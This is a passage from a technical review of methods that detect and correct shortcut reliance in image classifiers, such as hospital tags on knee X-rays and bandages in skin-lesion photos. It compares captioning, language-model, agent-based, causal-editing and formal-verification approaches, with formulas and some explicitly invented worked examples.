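| Knee X-rays | Letters | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Skin lesions | Coloured bandages | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Cartons and storage chests | Chinese watermark | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

On the knee images, three established methods of rebalancing training reached only 40.0% to 47.7%. Almost all the improvement came from deleting patches, with the network's weights unchanged. The method deleted at least one patch from every tagged knee and none from the untagged ones, so accuracy on untagged knees couldn't have changed before retraining. This is good evidence that the letters had been misleading the classifier, since deleting patches at random would be unlikely to more than double its accuracy on the worst group.

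The results would have been the same without the descriptions, so they aren't evidence that the descriptions helped. The knee data were also easy to cluster. Clustering separated tagged from untagged knee images perfectly, compared with 76% accuracy on the skin images. The method uses only two clusters, so it works best when one shortcut dominates. On celebrity faces, removing one shortcut led the classifier to rely on others.

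Some of the same researchers, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, later left out the language step in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a small additional network to separate a classifier's mixed internal signals into more specific ones, then switched off the 1% that correlated most with the shortcut. Using 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, this raised one standard network's worst-group accuracy on skin lesions from 33.5% to 74.9%. But whoever labels those images must already know about the bandages, whereas a description is most useful to people who haven't noticed them.

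### Comparing mistakes with correct answers

Unlike clustering, an older approach uses the classifier's mistakes to find candidate features. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bias-to-Text, which uses a captioning model to describe all the images of one class that the classifier gets wrong, then extracts the most typical keywords from the captions.

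Many of these keywords are useless. Captions of misclassified waterbirds will contain the word "bird", but so will captions of correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues therefore score each keyword with CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into vectors, so that software can measure how well a word fits an image. For a keyword $a$,

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

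where $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity between the keyword and a set of images, and $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the images of that class that the classifier gets wrong and right. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09. (A difference between two raw similarities can't exceed 2, so the published scores must be on a larger scale.) Keywords with higher scores also picked out images on which the classifier did worse, with a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a measure of accuracy.

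The keyword usually names the opposite of what the classifier relies on. The waterbirds it gets wrong are in front of bamboo, which suggests that it uses water to recognise the others. Similarly, the keyword for a blond-hair classifier was "man", because most of the blond people in its training data were women.

Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the training images into groups, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% to 90.7% on birds and from 47.7% to 90.4% on hair colour, about as high as with each dataset's own group labels. For familiar photographs, a few automatically chosen keywords can therefore replace much of the manual labelling.

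A high score still doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the feature. Kim and colleagues looked at photos labelled "fly" in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, and found that "bee" was typical of the ones a classifier got wrong. Those photos actually showed bees and had been mislabelled.

The method also depends on the classifier making enough mistakes. In Kuhn and colleagues' knee validation set, only five arthritic knees had a tag, and at 37.3% accuracy the classifier would get about three of them wrong. Three captions that mention a letter could easily be overlooked among the captions of all the other misclassified knees. If the validation set had no tagged arthritic knees, the classifier could rely heavily on the tag without making any mistakes that revealed this.

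### Reasoning over sentences

Single words can't express every shortcut. In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset in which one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, while the other had the boxes in random places. The words "yellow", "red" and "box" fit both classes equally well, and it takes a sentence to specify which box is on the left. LADDER gives a language model whole sentences to reason about, and the method identified the rule.

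The method first translates the classifier's internal representation of each image into the space of a CLIP-like model, where it can compare images with text. For one class, it then computes

$$\Delta = \text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\,\pi(\Phi(x)) - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\,\pi(\Phi(x))$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the classifier's representation of image $x$ and $\pi$ is the translation. The difference $\Delta$ points towards whatever is present in the images the classifier gets right and missing from those it gets wrong. LADDER retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference, from captions or radiology reports, and gives them to GPT-4o. GPT-4o never sees an image. It proposes features that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each.

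To check a proposal, LADDER measures how well each image matches the test sentences and treats images below a threshold as lacking the feature. If the classifier's error rate on those images is at least 10% above its rate for the whole class, LADDER reports them as a failing group. For chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, the drains that other models had used as a shortcut. The classifier was right for about 98% of the patients whose images matched the chest-tube sentences and 31% of the others.

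The tubes may not explain all of this large difference, because patients with and without them may also differ in how visible the collapsed lung is. The bird classifier was also right more often on waterbirds that LADDER identified as flying (97.3%) than on the rest (68.6%). The classifier could be using flying as a shortcut, or birds with their wings spread could be easier to recognise.

### When the text leaves out the shortcut

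Both methods can only find features that appear in the text. If no caption mentions the letter on a knee X-ray, Bias-to-Text can't extract "letter" as a keyword, and the scoring step can't add it. LADDER's test has the same problem because it only checks features that GPT-4o proposes from the retrieved sentences.

Captioning models leave things out, even in ordinary photographs. Kim and colleagues compared five of them on landbirds that the classifier had mistaken for waterbirds. All five led to the keyword "beach", but the default model was the only one to miss "boat" and the only one to find "lake". Combining several models would help with such gaps, but less so if they all tended to caption a radiograph as "an X-ray of a knee". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that captions may be uninformative for medical images. Uninformative captions are probably less of a problem for Kuhn and colleagues'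 method, because a letter fills much of the patch that LLaVA describes.

Radiology reports contain more medical detail than automatic captions. On chest X-rays, LADDER worked better with real reports than with text from two medical vision-language models. The reports came from different images, which works because LADDER only needs a varied supply of sentences. However, radiologists write reports about the patient, so they have little reason to mention the "R" that marks the patient's right side. A method that relies on these reports could therefore miss a classifier's reliance on the marker, even if it detects reliance on chest tubes.

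Metadata can supply some information that reports omit. Ghosh and colleagues also gave the language model metadata from mammograms, including the patient's age and technical settings from the image file. The model identified a 19.5% gap in accuracy between patients over 70 and the rest, and a 10% gap between images that encode brightness in two different ways. Metadata could reveal a difference between scanners that nobody would put in a caption, if the file records it.

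### An agent that runs experiments

A researcher who suspected the letter would probably add one to a few images and see what happened, and an AI agent can do the same. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, which used GPT-4V to write and run small programs. These could find the images that most strongly activated part of a network, generate or edit images, and measure how the network responded. MAIA used the results to choose its next experiment.

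One experiment used a dog-breed classifier that had learned to rely on the background. The researchers picked 50 informative neurons from its final layer, and MAIA tested which of them responded to a breed in any setting and kept 22. A simple model built on those 22 neurons reached 83.7% accuracy on images with changed backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier. Choosing 22 neurons by a standard statistical method gave 75.7%. Choosing neurons from descriptions of the images that activated them most, without running experiments, gave 78.6% at best. This suggests that running experiments helped.

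MAIA also made mistakes that human researchers make, such as drawing conclusions from small samples and favouring its existing hypothesis. Its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAIA, a successor to MAIA that tries to reduce such errors by testing its conclusions before reporting them. SAIA first experiments much as MAIA did, until it reaches a conclusion. A separate language model then writes prompts for 20 images of the object that the classifier is supposed to recognise. If the conclusion is right, ten should get high scores and ten should get low scores. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the two sets of scores aren't far enough apart, SAIA studies the exceptions and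 starts another round of experiments. In one case, it concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by their educational settings, but the highest scores went to images of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA revised its hypothesis.

Li and colleagues use a similar test to compare SAIA with other methods. They calculate a predictiveness score, which is the share of images for which the description correctly predicts whether the classifier's score will be high or low. Suppose an agent says a knee classifier scores knees as healthier when there is a letter on the film. The results below are invented.

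| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 images with a letter (predicted high) | 9 | 1 |
| 10 images without a letter (predicted low) | 3 | 7 |

The description is right about 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 images, so its predictiveness score is 0.80. A description unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would score about 0.5 on average.

The score depends heavily on which images are in the low group. Suppose a bench detector responds only to wood, and the agent's description is "wooden benches on beaches". If the low group contains only metal benches in cities, the description can get a perfect score even though the beach is irrelevant. Only wooden benches away from the beach would expose the mistake, because the description predicts low scores for them but the detector gives them high ones.

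### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues built 130 test models that rely by design on particular attributes. Each one combines an object detector with a second detector for some attribute, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. For example, one model might score birds higher when they are on beaches, and another might score buses higher when they are red. The researchers therefore know what each model relies on, but an explicit rule like this may be easier to uncover than a reliance that a network learns in training. The attributes fall into 18 types, which cover colours, materials, settings, the state of the object, and the age and gender of people in the picture, but not small marks such as hospital tags.

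SAIA's predictiveness scores rose over several rounds and ended above those of its rivals. Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose which of two descriptions was closer to the true rule. When the planted reliance was strong, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time over those of three rivals: an agent in the style of MAIA with the same tools, the best of ten such agents, and a method that described the highest-scoring images without running any experiments. This advantage is modest, since 50% would be a tie, and GPT-4 still preferred the description made without experiments in roughly two cases out of five. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is an old model, so a current one may well gain more from the same loop.

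Another ten models relied on two attributes. Five required both (for example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach), and SAIA identified both attributes in four of these. The other five required only one of the two, and SAIA identified both in just one. The MAIA-style agent did not identify both attributes in any of the ten.

When a classifier responds to either of two attributes, both are hard to find because changing one may not lower the score while the other is present. For example, if a detector responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, changing a wooden bench on a beach to metal leaves the score high, and an agent could conclude that the material doesn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA struggled because it stopped after finding one attribute, but this can explain only one of its four failures, since it found neither attribute in the other three. It concluded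 that the bench detector preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, which overlaps with both attributes but names neither correctly. A medical classifier that could use either a tag or the exposure of the film would be hard to describe for the same reason.

SAIA also did worse on unusual reliances, such as a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by women. SAIA's scores on these improved from round to round but stayed below those for more stereotypical patterns. Li and colleagues think the agent's assumptions limit which hypotheses it considers. The image generator also contributes, since it almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. This is worrying in a tool for finding shortcuts, because the shortcuts that most need finding are often unexpected.

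When Li and colleagues applied SAIA to two widely used models, it found that CLIP partly recognised teachers by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. They checked these findings on real photographs, where YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. The difference was much smaller for CLIP, whose average score for teachers was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one. On generated images, CLIP's scores had been 0.22 and 0.17, so generated images can give a misleading idea of how much a reliance matters in practice.

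A full run of ten rounds cost about $3, and most runs needed only two to four rounds, so cost is unlikely to stop anyone from trying this. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a network may still have a problem even if MAIA finds no evidence of one.

*DEXTER* and *UNBOX* (2026) describe ways to use generated images without an agent. Both methods search for images that a classifier responds to strongly, then summarise the images' features in words. Neither needs the training data, which could be useful when a hospital can't share its patients' scans.

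### Why an edit supports a causal claim

Suppose one hospital's X-rays have letters on them and are also darker than other hospitals' X-rays, and the classifier uses only the darkness. Captions of the X-rays it labels healthy would still mention letters more often than captions of the others. Accuracy would differ between X-rays with and without letters, and a language model could reasonably conclude that the classifier relies on the letters. But if someone pasted a letter onto an X-ray without changing its brightness, the classifier's output would stay the same.

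A caption can only show that a feature and a prediction occur together. An edit changes the feature and leaves the rest of the image alone, so any change in the output must come from the edit. *UNMASK* (2026) makes the same distinction for text classifiers. Many attributes may correlate with the label in the training data, but the trained model may use only some of them, so finding a correlation is only the first step.

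Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, take both steps. They generate pairs of images in which a small change flips the classifier's answer, have one model put each change into words, and have a language model look for a general pattern. They then test whether a proposed feature $c$ correlates with the classifier's answers, and edit images only for the most promising candidates. The causal concept effect is

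$$\text{CaCE} = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{x \text{ without } c} \left[M(x^{+c}) - M(x)\right] + \sum_{x \text{ with } c} \left[M(x) - M(x^{-c})\right]\right|$$

where $M(x)$ is 1 if the classifier assigns image $x$ to the class and 0 otherwise, $x^{+c}$ and $x^{-c}$ are the image after adding or removing the feature, and $N$ is the number of images. Imagine ten knee X-rays with a letter and ten without. If adding a letter changes four answers from arthritic to healthy, and removing one changes three from healthy to arthritic, the effect is 7/20 = 0.35. In the example with the dark films, it would be zero.

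The size of the effect also shows whether a description is complete. Zablocki and colleagues used a classifier that recognised red metal objects. The candidate "red metal object" had an effect of 62%, while three less exact candidates had effects between 12% and 43%. Adding a red object that isn't metal doesn't change this classifier's answer, so "red object" captures only part of the rule.

This reasoning assumes that the edit changes nothing else that matters. An editing model may blur the surroundings or leave traces that the classifier picks up. Researchers can check for this with a second edit that disturbs the image similarly without changing the feature. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which studies vision-language models, measures reliance as the error after a misleading edit minus the error after a matched control edit. On two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth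 as much as erasing the object did. DeGrave and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison on chest X-rays, between swapping the side markers and swapping random patches of the same size.

Newly generated images are weaker evidence than edited ones. A generated picture of a bench on a beach may also differ from one of a bench in an office in lighting, colours and type of bench. SAIA can edit images during its experiments, but its final check and the predictiveness score both use separately generated images. A high score shows that the description predicts the classifier's behaviour, but the classifier may be responding to something the generator tends to add along with the named feature.

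A hospital tag is simple to edit into an image. Kuhn and colleagues made their tagged knee images by cutting an "R" and an "L" out of a hand X-ray and pasting them into the corners of the knee X-rays. Testing whether a classifier uses the width of the joint space would be much harder, because the edited image would have to show a believable knee with a narrower gap and no other signs of disease.

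## How is the classifier's behaviour checked against an expert's description of each class?

In LVLM-VA, the Critic decides whether a classifier should use the image features it relies on, based on the class-level specification for the image's true class. A classifier clearly shouldn't rely on the letter on an X-ray, but a patch of bone beside the joint is harder to judge because it could show a sign of arthritis or something that happened to be common in one class of training images.

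### What the specifications contain

The table paraphrases five of the specifications that Koebler and colleagues used.

| Class | Features in the specification |
|---|---|
| Knee without osteoarthritis | Normal joint spacing, smooth joint surfaces, clear cartilage, no bone deformities |
| Knee with osteoarthritis | Narrowed joint spaces, bone spurs, worn cartilage, dense bone, irregular or deformed joints |
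| Benign skin lesion | Symmetrical shape, clear border, uniform brown or black colour, covers a small part of the image |
| Malignant skin lesion | Asymmetry, irregular border, several distinct colours, covers a large part of the image |
| Digit 6 | A line that starts at the top, curves down to the left and closes into a loop at the bottom |

The skin specifications cover asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, the first four criteria of the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use to spot melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The E stands for evolving, or change over time, which a single photograph can't show.

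Some of the specifications' wording fits the images poorly. Diameter is given as a share of the image, so a harmless mole photographed from very close up would match the malignant class on size. X-rays don't show cartilage directly. Radiologists infer its loss from a narrower gap between the bones, so "clear cartilage" gives the Critic nothing to check beyond the spacing. These flaws probably did little harm, because the Critic's verdicts hardly required such details.

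### From three images to one word per cluster

Koebler and colleagues have the Critic reason in six steps before it commits to an answer:

1. Examine the original image.
2. Identify the regions that belong to the true class.
3. Work out which part of the original image each cluster covers.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3.
5. Describe whether each cluster covers a relevant region.
6. Give a verdict on each cluster.

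The published knee prompt compresses these steps. It tells the Critic to find the key features of the class first and then, for each cluster, to describe the area, decide whether it contains relevant features and note whether it covers a letter. The verdict depends on step 3. If the Critic places the pink cluster on the joint when it lies on the "R", the verdict will be wrong even if the rest of the reasoning is sound.

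The Judge then converts the Critic's prose into a list with one colour and one "yes" or "no" per cluster. Its instructions are the same for every class in a dataset and include sample critiques paired with the right answers. In the knee example's critique, the grey cluster is on a small part of the knee and there is no spurious feature there, so the right answer is "yes". In the skin example, the grey cluster misses the lesion and covers part of a coloured patch, so the answer is "no".

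Koebler and colleagues see these pairs as a second way for an expert to steer the method. A radiologist who found the verdicts too lenient could write the answers that a few typical critiques should have led to, without changing the specifications.

Some clusters cover both the letter and part of the knee. For these, the knee Judge's rule is to answer "yes" if the cluster covers a large part of the relevant features and "no" otherwise. The critiques below are invented to show how the rule works.

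| Critic's finding | Judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The middle of the joint, no letter | Yes |
| The letter and the dark film around it | No |
| The letter and a thin strip of shin bone | No |
| The letter and half the joint | Yes |

In the last case, the classifier's use of the letter goes uncorrected on that image, which is a sensible trade-off for keeping half the joint. However, the rule doesn't define "large", and the Judge isn't given the image, so it has to rely on the Critic's wording to estimate how much of the joint a cluster covers.

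### Rejecting shortcuts or keeping core features

The Judge gets different questions in the knee and skin prompts. For knee images, a "no" means the cluster focuses on a spurious feature, while for skin images it means the cluster doesn't focus on the lesion. So a cluster over the dark edge of an X-ray would pass if it contained no letter, but a cluster over bare skin beside a mole would fail. In one skin image that Koebler and colleagues show, the Critic rejected every cluster except the one on the lesion.

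Rejecting only clear shortcuts is safer when nobody can reliably mark where the core features are. If the Critic overlooks a shortcut, the classifier is no worse than before. But the method corrects only the shortcuts that someone has thought to list.

Keeping only clear core features works when those features have a visible outline and nothing outside it matters. A skin lesion fits this fairly well. The method also removes shadows, reflections and other features that nobody described and the Critic didn't detect. But the surroundings may contain real information about the disease, which the classifier would learn to ignore. If a disease can appear anywhere in the image, the Critic has to locate it before selecting what to keep.

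Koebler and colleagues group the digits with the knees, where the Critic intervenes only against clear shortcuts. The published digit prompts are more like the skin prompts, because they ask whether each cluster lies on the digit. The difference hardly matters for these images, which contain little except a digit and a grey square.

Neither approach detects a shortcut inside the core region. A hair across a lesion occupies the same pixels as the lesion, and the exposure of an X-ray affects the joint as much as the rest of the film. In both cases the Critic could reasonably approve the cluster.

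The specification lists signs such as bone spurs, but Koebler and colleagues did not ask the Critic which part of the knee matters. They thought the model couldn't judge this. It would have to read the X-ray well enough to notice a small spur or a slightly narrowed gap, which is much harder than finding a letter. A wrong rejection would also train the classifier to ignore real signs of arthritis. Koebler and colleagues used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, so a current one may be able to do more.

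This choice meant that the knee specifications had very little effect on the verdict. In the Judge's example, any part of the knee counts as possibly relevant, so whether a cluster contains a bone spur doesn't change the verdict. Similarly, the Critic has to treat the lesion as the relevant part of a skin image, but it can find the lesion without being told that malignant ones tend to be asymmetrical.

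### The prompts name the shortcut

The prompts specify what the Critic should look for. The knee prompt describes the letters as spurious and usually found at the edge of the image, outside the joint. The skin prompt describes bandages as colourful patches, typically larger than the lesion. The digit prompt describes squares placed in the corners to confuse the classifier.

With this help, the Critic's task is close to a visual search for the letter and the cluster that covers it. The experiments provide good evidence that a large model can connect a known shortcut to the regions a classifier relies on, but little evidence about whether the Critic would object to a letter nobody had mentioned.

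The Critic also gets the true class. This is harmless for retraining, because the training images already have labels. But a hospital couldn't use the same prompts to check the classifier's decision on a new patient, whose diagnosis is still unknown.

Koebler and colleagues varied the models, the way of choosing images, the segmentation and the number of clusters, but they report no test, or ablation, that removes the specification or the name of the shortcut. This would be easy to test by running the Critic and Judge on the same 256 knee images with both pieces of text, with each one alone and with neither. If the verdicts stayed the same without the specification, which seems likely, the expert's sentence about joint spaces would be unnecessary for this dataset. If they got much worse when the letter wasn't named, the method would need an expert who already knew about the problem.

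The skin experiment comes closest to testing unnamed features, since the Critic rejects whatever lies outside the lesion. After retraining, the skin classifier lost less accuracy when Koebler and colleagues blurred the test images or changed their brightness or contrast. The improvement was 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points for the three changes they report. This is weak evidence because they compared the retrained classifier with the original, and extra training without masks might have had some of the same effect.

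Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that some expertise is hard to put into words, because experts often learn to recognise patterns by intuition. They also accept that a feature can be spurious in one context and important in another. They respond that an expert needs to describe only the core features or only the spurious ones, and that this is possible in most practical tasks.

The reply works for the knee, because a radiologist who can't fully explain how she recognises early arthritis can still say that the letter is irrelevant. But "most" is a guess based on three datasets whose shortcuts are easy to see. A radiologist also knows the signs of arthritis from her training, whereas to name a shortcut she has to know something about this particular set of images, which she may never have looked through. Sometimes neither describing the signs nor naming the shortcut would help, because some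 possible shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, aren't confined to a region that a Critic could reject.

### Rules that a computer can check

Words such as "relevant" and "large" leave a lot to the Critic and Judge. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, tried to make the expert's expectations precise enough to prove. They designed Con-spec, a small logical language for rules about concepts such as "wheels" or "metallic". One of their rules is

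$$\text{predict}(x, \text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

The rule requires that whenever the classifier labels an image $x$ as a truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears in its internal representation of the image. Con-spec also has "and", "or" and "not", so an expert can write longer rules. For example, a rule can require the classifier to label any image with metal and wheels but no ears as a truck or a car.

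To evaluate such a rule, a computer has to measure how strongly a concept is present. Mangal and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a vector $w$ of 512 numbers, and a head, which turns those numbers into a score for each class. They then translate the vector into CLIP's space, much as LADDER does:

$$z = Mw + d$$

The matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ are chosen so that $z$ is as close as possible to CLIP's own vector for the same image. Each concept has a direction $q$ in this space, which is the average of CLIP's vectors for several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". A concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and $q$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

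An invented example with two numbers instead of 512 shows how the rule works. The direction for wheels is (1, 0) and the direction for ears is (0, 1). An image with $z = (4, 3)$ has a length of 5, so its strength is 4/5 = 0.8 for wheels and 3/5 = 0.6 for ears, and the rule holds. An image with $z = (3, 4)$ has a strength of 0.6 for wheels and 0.8 for ears, so the classifier breaks the rule if it labels this image as a truck.

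Testing images one at a time can't rule out that some other image breaks the rule. Mangal and colleagues therefore have a solver search a whole region of vectors for a counterexample, meaning a vector $w$ that the head labels as a truck even though ears are at least as strong as wheels:

$$\frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert q_{\text{ears}} \rVert} \geq \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert q_{\text{wheels}} \rVert}$$

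The length of $z$ appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a condition that is linear in $z$. Because $z$ is linear in $w$, the condition is linear in $w$ too. The classifier's head is a single linear layer, so every condition in the search is linear and the solver finishes in seconds. If it finds no counterexample, the rule holds for every vector in the region.

They tried this on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, labelled for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes (wheels, metallic, rectangular, long, tall and text) and twelve irrelevant ones. Each rule pairs a relevant attribute with an irrelevant one, so there were 6 × 12 = 72 rules for trucks and 522 for all ten classes. In practice, experts would write the rules themselves.

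The classifier, a ResNet18, labelled 96.73% of the test images correctly. On test photos of trucks, most rules held at consistently high rates, except those involving text. Proving the rules for a whole region was much harder. Mangal and colleagues drew a box around the vectors of all images that the classifier labelled as trucks, from the lowest to the highest value of each of the 512 numbers. They then measured how badly each rule could fail anywhere inside the box. The rule that rectangular shapes should be stronger than patterns could fail by the least, while the rule that wheels should be stronger than coloured eyes could fail by a large amount.

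A box around only the correctly classified trucks reduced the violations for every rule, and splitting the trucks into 11 smaller boxes generally reduced them further. No rule failed in three of the small boxes, two for trucks and one for cars. But each of these contained only one valid vector, so proving a rule there is no better than testing a single image.

The boxes probably make the classifier look worse than it is. One corner of a box can combine the highest values from hundreds of different photos, which no real image would do. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such noise. They would prefer to search only the vectors that realistic images can produce, but nobody knows how to define that set exactly.

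The guarantee also depends on CLIP's directions matching what people mean by the words, and on the translation from the classifier's space to CLIP's. The translation accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors on the test images. In one case, CLIP correctly identified a plane that the classifier had labelled a ship, and the translated vector also indicated a ship. The translation therefore doesn't reproduce CLIP's output for the image, but this is somewhat reassuring because it preserved the mistake of the classifier, which is the model being examined.

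Mangal and colleagues are too generous when they interpret a rule that holds as a sign that the classifier predicts "truck" for the right reasons. The rule compares what is present in the representation, but the head may rely on something else. A classifier that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could still satisfy the rule, because photos of trucks contain wheels and rarely contain ears.

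For knee X-rays, an expert might write that a prediction of arthritis requires "narrowed joint space" to be stronger than "letter". CLIP would then need a reliable direction for narrowed joint space. Mangal and colleagues recommend leaving out any concept that the vision-language model represents poorly. With a general-purpose model, this could exclude most of what a radiologist would want to check.

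### Checking neurons against the ABCDE rule

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used a model trained on skin images to get around this problem in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, August 2025). SemanticLens, which comes mainly from the German research institute Fraunhofer HHI, compares an expert's list of concepts with the classifier's individual neurons.

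For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the part that matters. A CLIP-like model turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors, $\vartheta_k$, represents what the neuron responds to. The expert provides two lists, one of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The neuron's score for the valid list is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in \text{valid}} \left[ s(\vartheta_v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \right]$$

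where $s$ is cosine similarity, $\vartheta_v$ is the vector for concept $v$ and $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty text. Subtracting the empty text removes the similarity that a neuron would have to any caption at all. The score for the spurious list works the same way.

In an invented example, a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "band-aid", 0.18 to the closest valid concept and 0.22 to the empty text. Subtracting the empty-text similarity gives a spurious score of 0.08 and a valid score of −0.04, so SemanticLens marks the neuron as spurious. A spurious neuron is a concern only if the classifier uses it, so SemanticLens separately estimates how much each neuron contributed to the classifier's predictions, using concept relevance propagation, as LLEXICORP does.

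Some neurons match neither list, and Dreyer and colleagues recommend that a person inspect them. SemanticLens can therefore help find shortcuts that nobody listed, which Koebler and colleagues' knee prompts cannot do. In a network trained on ImageNet, several neurons relevant to the class "ox" matched none of the expected concepts. Inspection showed that they responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appeared in the ox photos.

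These suspicious features had a limited effect on the network's output. Dreyer and colleagues generated images that contained them but no ox. Images with only one of the features almost always got a lower ox score than real ox photos. When they combined an Indian person, a cart and palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the images. Even then, a random real ox photo had a 91% chance of scoring higher than a random generated image.

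For the melanoma test, Dreyer and colleagues examined a VGG-16 network trained on a public collection of skin images. They turned the ABCDE rule into concepts that a photograph can show, including an asymmetric lesion, a ragged border, a blue-white veil, a large lesion and, in place of "evolving", a crusty surface. Their list of spurious concepts contained hairs, band-aids, red skin, rulers, dark image corners and skin markings, which earlier studies had reported.

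Some neurons matched valid concepts such as the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. Others matched a ruler's scale, blue band-aids and red skin. The classifier relied strongly on red skin and band-aids to decide that an image did not show melanoma. It relied on rulers slightly more for melanoma than for the other class. This audit uses the expert's criteria much more than LVLM-VA does, because it compares every neuron with each item on the list. It can also reveal that a criterion is missing, if no neuron matches it. The Critic can only object to regions that the classifier uses, so it would not flag a classifier for ignoring ragged borders.

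Dreyer and colleagues then tried to correct the classifier in two ways. The quick way was to switch off the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the layer before the output. The slower way was to remove the affected images from the training set and retrain the network with artificial rulers, band-aids and similar artefacts added to random images. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly with both methods; for melanoma, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

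When they added the artefacts to test images with the 40 neurons switched off, a reddish tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the classifier much less sensitive. The audit had correctly identified red skin as a problem, but the neurons it labelled were probably not the only ones carrying information about redness.

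## How do written rules become corrections on individual images?

LVLM-VA needs no more language once the Judge has answered "yes" or "no" for every cluster. Software turns the answers into a correction mask, which has a 1 at every pixel the classifier should stop relying on and a 0 everywhere else. Koebler and colleagues define the mask at pixel $i$ as

$$A_i = \sum_{j=1}^{J} R_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[C_i = j]$$

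where $C_i$ is the cluster that contains pixel $i$, the bracket is 1 if that is cluster $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $R_j$ is 1 if the Judge rejected cluster $j$. Each pixel belongs to only one cluster, so the formula simply copies a cluster's verdict to all of its pixels. If a rejected cluster includes dark film around the letter, the mask covers the film too. A knee X-ray without a tag should get a mask of zeros.

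Other methods make a mask without using the classifier's attribution map. They use a vision-language model to locate whatever the written rule mentions, such as a bird, and treat the rest of the image as irrelevant. Both approaches then need a training procedure that makes the classifier less sensitive to the irrelevant pixels.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty for relying on masked pixels to the usual loss:

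$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} + \lambda \sum_{n}\sum_{i}\left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{k}\log p_{nk}\right)^2 + \gamma\sum_{j}\theta_j^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$ for image $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. An image adds 0.01 to the loss if the network gives the true class a probability of 99%, and 0.51 if it gives 60%.

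The second term is the penalty. The derivative measures how much the sum of the log probabilities over all classes would change if pixel $i$ of image $n$ became slightly brighter. Multiplying by the mask $A_{ni}$ removes from the penalty every pixel the classifier is allowed to use. Squaring makes the penalty positive whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the sum. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to predicting the correct labels.

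The third term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small, a common way to prevent overfitting. Koebler and colleagues switched it off by setting $\gamma$ to zero.

The penalty only discourages the network from using masked pixels. Ross and colleagues also considered rewarding large gradients on relevant pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and they should often be small for an image far from the boundary between two classes. They chose a penalty over deleting the masked pixels because even masks drawn by people can be imprecise, and a penalty lets the network keep using a pixel that helps it get the labels right.

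The best value of $\lambda$ varies a lot. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size. Koebler and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100,000 and chose 1 for both medical datasets. On the handwritten digits, accuracy improved as $\lambda$ rose towards 100,000, then dropped sharply because the correct labels had little influence on training.

### Eight critiqued images in every batch

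LVLM-VA retrains the classifier on small batches of images, each containing 8 critiqued images and 64 ordinary ones from the training set. The ordinary images have no mask, so only the first term applies to them. Koebler and colleagues include them so that the classifier doesn't forget the core features it has already learned.

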